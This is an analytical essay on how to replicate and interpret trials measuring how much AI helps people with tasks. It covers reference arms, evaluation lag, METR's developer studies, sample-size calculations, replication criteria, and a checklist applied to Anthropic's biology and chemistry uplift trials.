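| Success in the reference arm | 30% | 41% | +11 points |
| Success in the commercial arm | 40% (Model A) | 57% (Model B) | +17 points |
| Uplift from the reference model | 10 points | 16 points | +6 points |
| Uplift from the commercial model | 20 points | 32 points | +12 points |
| Commercial model's lead over the reference | 10 points | 16 points | +6 points |

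Without the reference arm, a reader would see commercial uplift rise from 20 to 32 points and might credit the whole increase to Model B. But the uplift from the reference model rose by 6 points, and its weights hadn't changed. People may have become better at using AI, or the new tasks may have suited it better. The increase in commercial uplift therefore splits into two parts:

12 points = 6 points (change in the reference model's uplift) + 6 points (change in the commercial model's lead)

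The control group's 5-point rise suggests that the new participants were more able, the tasks were easier or the ordinary internet had become more helpful.

Only the change in the lead can reasonably count as progress in commercial models, and even this requires assuming that whatever helped people get more out of the reference model would have increased the help they got from Model A by the same number of percentage points. That assumption could easily be wrong, because skilled users might gain more from a strong model than from a weak one. In that case, some of the last 6 points would also come from better users.

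The reference arm can fail in other ways:

- An open-weight model may be too weak to help with a hard task. If almost nobody succeeds with it in either trial, its results will reveal little about changes in the participants.
- By the time of the repeat, participants may find the old model frustrating. They will be used to newer systems and may expect less from it or give up sooner.
- The weights don't include the rest of the configuration. The team also has to keep the software that runs the model, the system prompt, the settings and the interface, and leave out live web search.
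- If the trial finds that the open-weight model gives a lot of help with something dangerous, nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

Sample size is probably the biggest obstacle. With 100 people in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the 6-point change in the lead would be about ±19 points. A study would need about 2,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small. An online study might recruit that many, but a laboratory trial with 77 people per arm could reliably detect only changes of about 30 points or more, so its reference arm could reveal a large change in how people use AI but would miss a gradual one.

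It is too late to add a reference arm to the Active Site trial. Someone could give a 2025 open-weight model to new participants, but there would be no 2025 result for that model to compare with theirs.

### How far published evaluations trail current models

A result can become outdated long before anyone tries to repeat it. *Frontier Lag* measured how far published AI evaluations trail the best models. The auditors began with 112,303 records from OpenAlex, a database of research papers, dated from January 2022 to April 2026. They used a language model to identify, from titles and abstracts, 18,574 papers that tested named models on work in areas such as medicine, law, coding and education. Two people checked a sample of the model's judgements.

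For each paper, the auditors took the most capable model tested and compared it with the best one publicly available at the time of the test. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. About 17% of the papers had no gap.

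The size of the gap is much less certain than its existence. Most papers don't give a test date, so the auditors assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was 14.84 points if they assumed no delay and 3.83 if they assumed a year. Among the 746 papers that gave usable dates, it was 3.52. Those papers may have been more careful in other ways too, but the result is a good reason not to treat 10.45 as a precise figure.

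The audit also found that papers often tested a weaker model when a better one from the same family was available. Among 4,014 papers where such a comparison was possible, the median gap was 12.63 points. But 2,588 of the comparisons paired GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. That pair qualified only because the database put the releases exactly 90 days apart, which was the limit. Moving GPT-4's release date one day earlier, to match OpenAI's date, lowered the median to 8.54.

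The auditors estimate that 52.5% of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. This makes the lag more harmful, since a doctor who reads that "AI" failed at a diagnosis can't tell that the researchers used an old model. Newer models wouldn't necessarily have reversed the findings, though. The auditors expected papers with negative conclusions to have used older models than papers with positive ones, but their main analysis found no clear difference. They didn't rerun any of the evaluations, and they warn that a finding isn't necessarily less accurate because the model tested was further from the frontier.

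The audit covers AI evaluations in general, so its figures don't show how far uplift trials lag behind. Active Site would probably do well on the audit's measure, because participants could use some of the best models available that summer. The delay came after the trial, as the paper is dated 180 days after the last session, the interval the audit assumes for a typical paper. By the end of 2026, most of the models were no longer available.

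### Is an exact repeat worth the trouble?

Some people would say that an exact repeat is worthless once the model is gone. A government deciding how to regulate current models wants to know what those models can do, and a second trial of Claude Opus 4 wouldn't show that. Such a trial could also cost well over a million dollars. Even with the original weights, the repeat wouldn't be exact, because the participants would differ from those of 2025.

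The opposing argument is that without an exact repeat, nobody can tell whether a different result reflects an error in the first trial or progress in the models. If a 2027 trial found that new models double a novice's odds of completing the core workflow, the models might have improved since 2025, or the 2025 models might also have doubled the odds and the first trial failed to detect it. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, because so few control participants succeeded. A graph joining the 2025 and 2027 estimates could therefore show rapid progress where there had been little or none.

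This second argument is correct about the problem, but an exact repeat might not solve it, because another trial of the same size would have the same poor chance of detecting a doubling. Repeating only the cell culture task would be more informative, because more people succeeded at it. Even so, if the true effect were the 13.6 percentage points the trial observed, a new team would need about 200 people in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting it with a standard two-sided test.

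The first argument also has a weakness. After a company retires a model, other models, including open-weight ones, may offer the same help. An estimate for mid-2025 models can stay relevant for years if people can download a model that is about as useful.

Whether to attempt an exact repeat should depend on the claim. Researchers who want to know whether a current model is safe to release should test that model and spend nothing on its predecessors, but a claim that uplift has risen or fallen since an earlier trial needs a link to that trial. In a cheap online study, a preserved snapshot or a large reference arm can provide that link. In a laboratory study, either would usually require too many participants, so it is more realistic to replay the old prompts and compare how many participants reached each step. This can show whether the models still make the mistakes that held people back in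 2025, but not how many more people would succeed without those mistakes.

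## Planning a replication and reading its result

Researchers can check an uplift result by re-analysing the original data, repeating the trial as closely as possible, or running an updated version with current models. These options differ greatly in cost and test different claims. The table applies them to the Active Site trial.

| | Re-analysis | Close repeat | Updated repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
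| New participants | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI models | – | Those of mid-2025, or the nearest substitutes | Current ones |
| Claim tested | The 2025 data support the paper's conclusions | Mid-2025 models gave novices little help with the core workflow | Current models give novices little help with the core workflow |
| Possible reasons for a different result | A mistake, or a conclusion that depends on the method of analysis | Chance, or a difference between the trials that nobody intended | Either of those, or better models |

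Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) write in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* that "there is no such thing as exact replication." Their example is an American study from 2009 that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on what the original claim was about.

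AI models raise the same question. A claim about o3 has to be tested on o3, but a claim about the best chatbots on sale now has to be tested on newer models. The team should state in its registration which claim it is testing. Otherwise, people who dislike the result can easily decide afterwards that the study was never really a replication.

Re-analysis should come first when the data are available. It takes far fewer resources than a laboratory trial, and it could reveal an error in the original analysis that changes what is worth repeating.

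### Success rates in social science

Nobody has repeated enough uplift trials to calculate how often their results replicate. The closest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme that checked social and behavioural research published from 2009 to 2018.

Reruns of the same analysis succeeded far more often when data and code were shared. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues precisely reproduced 75% of papers when they had both the data and the code, 43% when they had only the data, and 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from its original sources. Some of this gap may exist because careful researchers are more likely to share, but without the code, a re-analyst clearly has to guess how parts of the analysis were done.

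Different analyses of the same data usually led to the same conclusion but often to a different estimate in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2026). At least five analysts independently examined one claim from each of 100 studies. Of their re-analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. The new estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the original in 34% of re-analyses and within 0.2 in 57%. It is therefore quite normal for a re-analysis of an uplift trial to produce a slightly different percentage.

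Claims held up less often when tested with new data. Teams in Tyner and colleagues' study tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers, usually with more than enough participants to detect an effect of the original size. For 49% of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and in the original direction. For another 40%, the replication found no clear effect, and for 10% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. The typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

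A replication of the Active Site cell culture task would need about 200 people per arm if the true effect matched the original estimate, but more than 800 if the effect were half that size.

Some of the shrinkage in SCORE occurred because it tested only positive findings. Studies that overestimate an effect are more likely to reach significance, so their estimates tend to fall in replications. The main Active Site result was slightly negative and far from significant, so there is no similar reason to expect it to shrink, and it could easily move in either direction.

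### Why one repeat can't explain a gap

Suppose that a repeat finds more uplift than the original trial. The gap between the two estimates combines the effects of every change between them:

gap = changes in AI configuration, participants, tasks, control condition and date + chance

Repeating a trial once with a newer model measures only the total change in uplift, which can have several causes. Imagine two trials, run two years apart, with 75 people per arm. In the first, 20% of the control group and 30% of the AI group succeed. In the second, the figures are 20% and 45%, so uplift has risen from 10 percentage points to 25. The new model may be better, or the new participants may have had two more years of practice with chatbots. The team may also have written clearer instructions that people could paste into the chatbot, or blocked AI more effectively in the control group. Any of these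 could account for the whole rise. So could chance, because the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point increase runs from about −5 to +35 points.

If the control group's success rate had jumped from 20% to 40%, the cause would have to be something other than the AI configuration, such as more able participants or easier tasks, unless control participants were secretly using AI. An unchanged rate is reassuring but proves less, because the effects of more able participants and harder tasks could cancel out.

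The best way to isolate one cause is to vary it within a single trial. If a team randomly assigns people to an old model, a new model or no AI, all three groups can have the same tasks and staff over the same period. Any difference between the two AI groups that is too large for chance then comes from the AI. The same approach works for comparing two control conditions or two sets of instructions, but a team can't randomize the year in which people take part. Testing old and new versions of four factors in every combination would take 16 trials, so a realistic plan is to change one factor, hold the others as steady as possible, and measure whatever can't be held steady.

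The Active Site co-author's post for METR suggests a continuous trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence. The team would keep recruiting participants and observe their performance as new models came out. Staff, tasks and equipment could stay the same, and each model would have a control group from the same weeks. This would measure progress much better than two separate trials, although someone would have to keep a laboratory open and staffed.

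### METR's developer studies

The closest thing to a repeated uplift trial is METR's work on software development. In early 2025, METR tested how AI affected experienced programmers, and in August it began a follow-up with the same basic design and some of the same participants.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first study. The developers had contributed to their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed real tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they couldn't, they were allowed search engines but not chatbots or AI autocomplete. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent on each task.

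The study randomised tasks instead of people, so every developer worked under both conditions. This removes most of the noise from differences between developers, which allowed a trial with 16 of them to produce a usable estimate.

| | First study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first study |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
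| Pay per hour | $150 | $50 |
| AI tools | Mainly the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | Newer tools, with growing use of agents such as Claude Code and Codex |
| Change in time when AI was allowed | 19% more (95% interval: 2% more to 39% more) | Returning developers: 18% less (38% less to 9% more). New developers: 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

In the first study, AI slowed developers down. They had predicted that it would cut their time by 24%, and economists and machine learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. Even afterwards, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence that five contributed.

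METR (2026) published the follow-up figures in February 2026 and warned against trusting them much. The minus signs have already caused confusion. METR writes of a "speedup of -18%", meaning 18% less time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review from August 2026, describes the returning developers' estimate as "essentially unchanged", although it had gone from 19% more time to 18% less. The review doesn't explain this reading, which may come from ignoring the change of sign. Writing that tasks took 18% less time would have been harder to misread.

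Neither follow-up estimate is statistically significant on its own, but the change since the first study is larger than chance would easily explain. For returning developers, the time taken with AI went from 1.19 times the time without it to 0.82 times, a fall of about 31%. Treating the two studies as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 50% for that fall. The interval is approximate because ten developers took part in both studies.

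It would still be wrong to attribute the whole change to the newer AI. Six of the original developers were missing, hourly pay had fallen by two-thirds, the tasks were new, and people had had more practice. The spread of AI had also changed who would take part and on which tasks.

Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One participant compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to Uber. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others submitted tasks but failed to finish those randomly assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. Agents also made it harder to measure the time spent on each task, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

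Holding back tasks can make a study understate how much time AI saves. Suppose 100 tasks each take an hour without AI. AI cuts 60 of them to 57 minutes and the other 40 to 30 minutes, saving 23% of the time overall. If developers withhold 30 of the 40 tasks on which AI helps most, the study will measure a saving of only 11%, even with perfect randomisation and accurate timing.

METR argues that its estimates therefore probably understate the true benefit. This is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing where AI helps them. Developers in the first study misjudged even the direction of the average effect, which gives some reason for doubt. They could still be good at ranking tasks by how much AI helps, and the benefit is hard to misjudge when an agent finishes a job alone in ten minutes.

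Some selection also occurred in the first study. In a LessWrong post, *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. Comparing the studies therefore means comparing two selected sets of tasks, and nobody knows exactly how much the selection grew.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) states the positive finding more firmly, suggesting that recent models cause "material acceleration", but calls the trial method "now unreliable". METR is considering several alternatives. Shorter, better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same tasks would stop participants from choosing their own, but would make the experiment somewhat less realistic. Randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would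 also reduce selective choice of tasks, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would sign up, and the study would need more people.

Surveys don't need a no-AI condition. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people how much AI had changed the value of their work. Respondents estimated that AI had multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers had been in the first study. The survey measured value rather than speed, so it isn't a direct check on the follow-up.

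A future biology trial could face the same difficulty. Active Site required its participants to accept random assignment, which in 2025 meant possibly spending eight weeks without AI. By 2027, the people who use AI most may refuse. A team repeating the trial should count everyone who declines for this reason and ask them about their experience with AI, so that readers can see who is missing from the sample.

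### How many participants?

The Active Site team planned for 75 people per arm. That number comes from a standard formula for comparing two success rates:

n = [z₁√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of people in each arm, p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI, and p̄ is their average. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold. It is 1.645 for a one-sided test at 0.05, and 2.807 for a two-sided test at 0.005, the stricter threshold that some researchers want for new claims. The value of z₂ depends on power, the chance of detecting the effect if it is real. For 90% power it is 1.282.

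Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core workflow. With their one-sided test, this gives

n = (1.645 × 0.6456 + 1.282 × 0.6272)² ÷ 0.216² ≈ 74.6

which rounds up to 75. For the stricter threshold, 2.807 replaces 1.645, and the answer is 146.7, or 147 people.

In the end, five of the 76 control participants succeeded. Their odds of success were 5 to 71, so doubling the odds gives 10 to 71, a success rate of 12.3%. The gap to detect is then only 5.8 points:

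n = (1.645 × 0.4139 + 1.282 × 0.4119)² ÷ 0.05767² ≈ 439.4

| Effect to detect, with 90% power | Without AI | With AI | One-sided 0.05 | Two-sided 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The gap Active Site planned for | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 per arm | 147 per arm |
| A doubling of the odds from the observed rate | 6.6% | 12.3% | 440 per arm | 859 per arm |

A repeat designed to detect a doubling would need 880 people in total, nearly six times as many as took part in 2025. A team that uses Fisher's exact test, as Active Site eventually did, would need slightly more people because that test is more conservative. A common correction for it raises the group sizes from 75 to about 84 and from 440 to about 474.

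The original plan was reasonable given its assumed success rates, but two of those rates were far too high. The team expected 53% of control participants to succeed in cell culture, 58.5% in molecular cloning and 42% in virus production. The actual rates were 55%, 18% and 12%. The paper also describes cell culture success as much higher than anticipated, which is hard to reconcile with the planning figure of 53%. A new team can plan with the observed rates, which are among the trial's most useful results.

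The team can't base its sample size on the original estimate of uplift, though. Confirming a fall of 1.4 points would take an enormous sample, and nobody needs that result. The sample should be large enough to detect the smallest uplift that would matter.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* allows looser thresholds than 0.005 for direct replications. This makes sense for a close repeat of a positive finding, because the original already provides some evidence. A repeat updated with new models tests a new claim, so a team that accepts the argument for 0.005 should use it there.

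Detecting a change in uplift between two trials takes more people than detecting an uplift of the same size in one trial. The uncertainty of both estimates counts, so each trial needs twice as many people as the single trial would, or four times as many in total. At success rates like these, even 440 people per arm in both trials won't be enough to detect a change of 5.8 points.

When so few people succeed, a team may do better to choose cell culture, or the number of steps each person completes, as its primary outcome. It must register that choice before it starts, and accept that completing more steps may not lead to more finished work.

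### Deciding in advance what counts as success

Reasonable criteria can give different answers about whether a study replicated. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria to their replications, and the success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%.

A hypothetical repeat of the Active Site trial shows how replication criteria can give conflicting results. Suppose a new team recruits 440 people per arm, and 54 succeed with AI and 29 without it. The uplift is 5.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 9.5. The original estimate was −1.4, with an interval of −9.9 to +6.9.

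| Criterion | SCORE papers that met it | Does the invented repeat meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| New result is significant and in the original direction | 49% | Doesn't suit an original result that wasn't significant |
| Original estimate is inside the new interval | 29% | No |
| New estimate is inside the original interval | 39% | Yes |
| New estimate is inside an interval that allows for the uncertainty of both studies | 51% | Yes |
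| Combined data are significant in the original direction | 75% | No, the combined data favour AI |

A team that chose its criterion after seeing these numbers could announce either a success or a failure.

Checking whether the two confidence intervals overlap is a poor test of replication, though many readers rely on it. Very small trials have such wide intervals that they overlap with almost anything, so a sloppy replication is more likely to pass than a careful one. Overlap can also hide a real change. In METR's studies, the returning developers' interval overlapped with the original one, yet the rough calculation above suggests that the effect had changed.

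It is better to calculate an interval for the difference between the two uplift estimates. In the invented example, the difference is 7.1 points, with a 95% interval of −1.3 to +15.5. The repeat trial gives good evidence that AI helped its participants (P = 0.004), but the two trials are still statistically compatible, mainly because the first trial's estimate was so imprecise.

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest uplift that would change a decision, and the people who will use the result should set it. For example, a company might decide that a rise of 10 percentage points in the completion rate for the core workflow would justify stronger safeguards. The post for METR gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find, not as a proposed threshold. A team should also give the threshold as a ratio, because a 5-point rise is small relative to a success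 rate of 55% but nearly doubles a rate of 6.6%.

Once a team has a threshold, it can use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out an effect that large. An ordinary test only checks whether the data are inconsistent with no effect, so a high P value may only mean that the trial was too small. The usual equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between the threshold and its negative. For the Active Site trial, that interval runs from −8.3 to +5.4 points, so the trial is evidence that AI had no large effect in either direction if the threshold is 10 points, but it is inconclusive if the threshold is 5. The threshold is only meaningful if the team sets it before seeing the data, so picking 9 points now would not settle the matter.

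For a safety decision, usually only the upper end matters, since nobody needs safeguards against an AI system that makes novices worse. Even so, ruling out a rise of 5 percentage points would take about as many people as detecting one: about 420 per arm, assuming AI has no effect and 6.6% of people succeed.

Tyner and colleagues also describe a correspondence test, which checks both whether the original and the repeat differ significantly and whether the difference is small enough to ignore. The possible verdicts are equivalent, trivially different, different and indeterminate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the invented repeat is indeterminate, even after 880 people have spent eight weeks in a laboratory, because its interval for the difference includes both zero and 15.

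Another criterion, called small telescopes, suits an original study that found an effect. It uses the effect size that the original would have had a 33% chance of detecting. If the replication shows that the true effect is smaller than that, the original was too small to provide good evidence for it. Active Site had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling, so a claim of a modest benefit based on its primary outcome alone would have needed a larger study.

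A registration for an updated repeat could include a rule like this one:

"We will conclude that current models provide important uplift if the whole 95% interval is above 10 points, and that they do not if the whole interval is below 10 points. Otherwise we will call the trial inconclusive. We will report the difference from the 2025 estimate with its interval, but will not attribute the difference to the models alone."

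### Two biology studies that don't replicate each other

People often contrast the Active Site trial with the study by Zhang and colleagues, a team mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The Active Site trial found almost no difference in completing the core workflow, while Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift, so it can look as though one of the studies failed to replicate.

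Zhang and colleagues gave novices questions and computer tasks from eight biology benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI from task to task, in a fixed order. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 47 people with a technical background to work either with or without AI, and most of them did a single task.

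Their headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, although the abstract describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate. Accuracy slightly more than tripled, from about 5% to just over 17%. The equivalent odds ratio for the Active Site core workflow is 0.78.

The gains varied between tests. On a virology troubleshooting test, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, above the 0.222 that experts scored without AI. On a molecular biology test, novices with AI scored 0.253, below the experts' 0.325 and the 0.492 that a model scored alone. Participants in both conditions were overconfident. Those who said they were 100% sure scored about 0.45 with AI and 0.35 without.

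The study has some weaknesses that a replication could fix. A few participants found questions from two of the benchmarks online. The ten people who switched conditions did so in a predictable order. According to the abstract, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting risky information despite the models' safeguards, but according to the main text they gave no indication of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than reporting that they had none.

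The two studies had several models in common, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Nearly everything else differed. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to tasks that took hours. Their participants had programming skills and used models with safeguards in place. Hong and colleagues at Active Site ran an eight-week course, mostly for undergraduates, and scored the cells, DNA and viruses that participants made by hand. These participants used models with the safety classifiers turned off.

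The Active Site study and Zhang and colleagues' study test different claims, so both results could be correct, and the first doesn't count against the second. A replication of Zhang and colleagues' study would need new novices and the same or similar written tasks. If it found no uplift, that would count against their result.

The teams weren't fully independent either. Hong and colleagues thank Scale AI for helping to run the trial, and several SecureBio staff, including three of Zhang's co-authors, for helping with its design and operations. A replication is more convincing when it comes from people with no connection to the original, though this overlap is no reason to distrust either study.

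No such replication seems to exist. By mid-2026, researchers and companies had published at least 11 trials that compared people's performance on biology tasks with and without AI. The trials used different models, participants, tasks and scoring, and none appears to be an independent repeat of another. Most involved written plans or questions. Hong and colleagues describe earlier laboratory studies as rare, and either short or limited to ten participants or fewer. The Los Alamos pilot is the closest to their trial, but it was much smaller and lasted only three days. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with experienced biologists, who may be able to do more with the same advice.

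A new trial could connect the two kinds of study by giving the same novices both written and laboratory tasks. For example, before starting molecular cloning, participants could submit a written plan for experts to score without knowing who had used AI. If AI greatly improved the plans but not the finished DNA, the obstacle would be the laboratory work. If it improved neither, the written benchmarks would be a poor guide to how much AI helps novices in a laboratory.

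## Judging a developer's report of its own experiment

Most people who rely on an uplift result will never repeat the trial or see its data. They will have only a page or two in a system card, written by the company that built the model, ran the trial and decided to release the model. They can still learn a good deal by checking, in the right order, which details are missing.

### Ten questions

The questions start with whether the AI made any difference and end with whether the trial justifies the company's decision. Each claim depends on the ones above it, so the trial doesn't firmly support the claim in the row with the first missing answer or any claim below it.

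| | Question | Without an answer, the trial can't support the claim that... |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did a control group do the same task without the AI? | AI made any difference |
| 2 | Did chance decide who got the AI? | AI access caused the difference |
| 3 | What could the control group use? | the model adds to what people already have |
| 4 | Who scored the work, and did they know which arm it came from? | the AI arm's work was better |
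| 5 | How many people were in each arm, and how uncertain is the result? | uplift is above or below a particular size |
| 6 | Which model variant did participants use, with what tools and safeguards? | the result applies to the released model |
| 7 | Who took part? | it applies to the people the company is worried about |
| 8 | What was the task, and how long did people have? | it applies to a serious attempt |
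| 9 | What result would have changed the decision? | the trial supports the decision |
| 10 | What did the company withhold, and who outside has checked it? | readers needn't take the company's word for the rest |

A partial answer leaves a claim weakly supported but possibly true. Even a missing answer doesn't prove the claim false, because the company may have randomised its participants without mentioning it, and other evidence may support the claim.

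This order keeps readers from being impressed by the wrong details. A report might describe the participants, the model and the time limit very well, but if every participant had the AI, readers can't calculate uplift from it.

### The Claude 4 trial

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes a bioweapons planning trial. Anthropic wanted to know whether either model needed ASL-3 safeguards, its stronger protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use such weapons. Groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan. The control group averaged 25%, the Sonnet 4 group 42%, and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic reports uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. All participants made critical errors.

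The marks below are for the card's account of the trial.

| | Anthropic's answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control group | Yes | Given |
| 2. Random assignment | No mention | Absent |
| 3. Control group's resources | "Basic internet resources", with nothing about chatbots or AI summaries | Partial |
| 4. Scoring | Deloitte used a detailed rubric; nothing on blinding or agreement between graders | Partial |
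| 5. Numbers and uncertainty | 8–10 people per group, and averages with an unexplained "±" | Partial |
| 6. Model variant | Safeguards removed, extended thinking and research tools available; no version identifiers | Partial |
| 7. Participants | Contractors hired through SepalAI and Mercor, described elsewhere as novices; no education or experience | Partial |
| 8. Task and time | A written acquisition plan, in up to two days | Given |
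| 9. Decision | Uplift up to 2.8 times is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | Given |
| 10. Withheld details | Some thresholds and results are private; outside testers received the full assessment, but there is no statement from them about the trial | Partial |

Anthropic calls the trial "controlled" but doesn't state how people ended up in each group. If one hiring company had supplied most of the control group and the other most of the AI users, the gap between the groups could partly reflect differences in whom the companies recruited. Nothing suggests that this happened, but a reader can't rule it out.

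The control group's resources also need more explanation. In another post, Anthropic argues that the internet is the right comparison because it is the most easily accessible alternative to AI. That is sensible, but in the system card the company states that it measures success against what people could achieve with tools from 2023. The internet of 2025 contained many more AI-written answers, so a control group using it might do better than one using the internet of 2023, and the experiment would then underestimate uplift over the 2023 baseline.

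### An unexplained "±"

The average scores are 25% ± 13% for the control group, 63% ± 13% for Opus 4 and 42% ± 11% for Sonnet 4. Anthropic doesn't define the "±". It could be the standard deviation (how much individual scores varied), a 95% margin of error for the average, or the standard error, which is about half that margin. With nine people in each group, a standard approximation for ratios gives very different 95% intervals for uplift depending on which of the three it is.

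| Meaning of "±" | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 times | 1.2 to 2.5 times |
| 95% margin of error | 1.4 to 4.4 times | 0.9 to 3.0 times |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 times | 0.5 to 5.3 times |

Under all three readings, the interval for Opus 4 extends above 2.8, the highest uplift that Anthropic considered acceptable. The estimate of 2.53 was below that limit, but given the uncertainty, Anthropic was right to judge it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3 and to release the model with the stronger safeguards.

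Anthropic released Sonnet 4 with weaker safeguards, but only the first reading of "±" puts the model's whole interval below 2.8. Participants also used an earlier snapshot that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the released model, so the trial may have understated the uplift. Anthropic had other evidence, including tests by Deloitte's biosecurity staff that placed Sonnet 4 clearly below Opus 4. But a reader can't tell whether the trial alone supported the decision, and the card could have explained "±" in one more sentence.

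This trial could not have reached the upper threshold, an uplift of 5 times. The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect scores for everyone using Claude would have given an uplift of only 4 times. Anthropic also gives an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the average scores, the trial could not have reached it either, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. Both thresholds would have been attainable only if the control group had averaged 20% or less, so in practice only the 2.8 threshold mattered.

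Anthropic acknowledges that written plans are much weaker evidence than real attempts, which also require practical skill, materials and persistence. McCaslin and colleagues cite Anthropic's trial as an example of a test that can provide valuable information but may be less useful if outsiders can't scrutinise its method.

### Two trials from 2026

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in more detail. Anthropic asked biologists with PhD-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, to write a protocol for a difficult virology task. Graders used a 96-point rubric that listed 18 critical errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for those with Claude Opus 4.6. No participant produced a complete protocol.

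The June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, includes a chemistry trial. Anthropic had seven PhD chemists work with the model and three with only the internet. This was the most recent comparison with an internet-only group in Anthropic's cards up to September.

| | Mythos Preview, virology | Mythos 5, chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Control group | Given: internet only | Given: internet only |
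| 2. Random assignment | Absent | Absent |
| 3. Control group's resources | Partial: no list of permitted tools | Partial: no list of permitted tools |
| 4. Scoring | Partial: a rubric, but nothing on who graded or whether they were blinded | Partial: outside experts graded the work; nothing on blinding |
| 5. Numbers and uncertainty | Partial: 6 controls, 10 people with Opus 4.6 and 12 with Mythos Preview; no interval for uplift in the text | Partial: 7 and 3 people, with no scores |
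| 6. Model variant | Partial: an earlier version without safeguards | Partial: an earlier version without safeguards |
| 7. Participants | Partial: PhD-level biologists, with nothing on AI skill | Partial: PhD chemists, with nothing on AI skill |
| 8. Task and time | Given: 16 hours over three days for the AI groups | Partial: no time limit |
| 9. Decision | Partial: fewer than 1.8 critical errors would be "notable" | Absent |
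| 10. Withheld details | Absent | Absent |

The virology account improves on the Claude 4 card by giving the exact size of each group. It also discloses that participants in an earlier trial, with Claude Opus 4.5, had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, which makes comparisons between the models less reliable. But no decision depended on the benchmark for a "notable" result, because Anthropic had already decided to treat Mythos Preview as capable of helping with known weapons.

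The chemistry account is much less detailed. Anthropic concludes that the model gave "significant uplift" over the control group but doesn't publish either group's scores. "Significant" might mean statistically significant or just large. With groups of seven and three, a two-sided rank test would have given a P value of about 0.017 even if every chemist with Mythos 5 had outscored every chemist without it. The graders also used a scale that rated how much help the model gave, and it is unclear how they applied it to people who had no model.

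Both trials used an earlier variant of the model than the one released. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared the two versions on automated tests and judged their risky capabilities to be comparable. For Mythos 5, it states that it made no direct comparison but expected the versions to be broadly similar, so that assurance deserves less weight.

In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic tells the public that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift" in biology. The June card contains no biology comparison with an internet-only group, so the claim rests mainly on expert ratings and other exercises. It may well be true, and it was a reason for restricting the model, but it is not the result of a controlled trial.

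### Exercises without a control group

Some studies that companies call uplift trials report no control group. In a second Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists used the model to write catastrophic scenarios, and experts judged how much it had helped them. The account doesn't include a group that worked without the model. Expert graders can find errors in a plan, but without that comparison they have to guess what the biologist would have written without AI.

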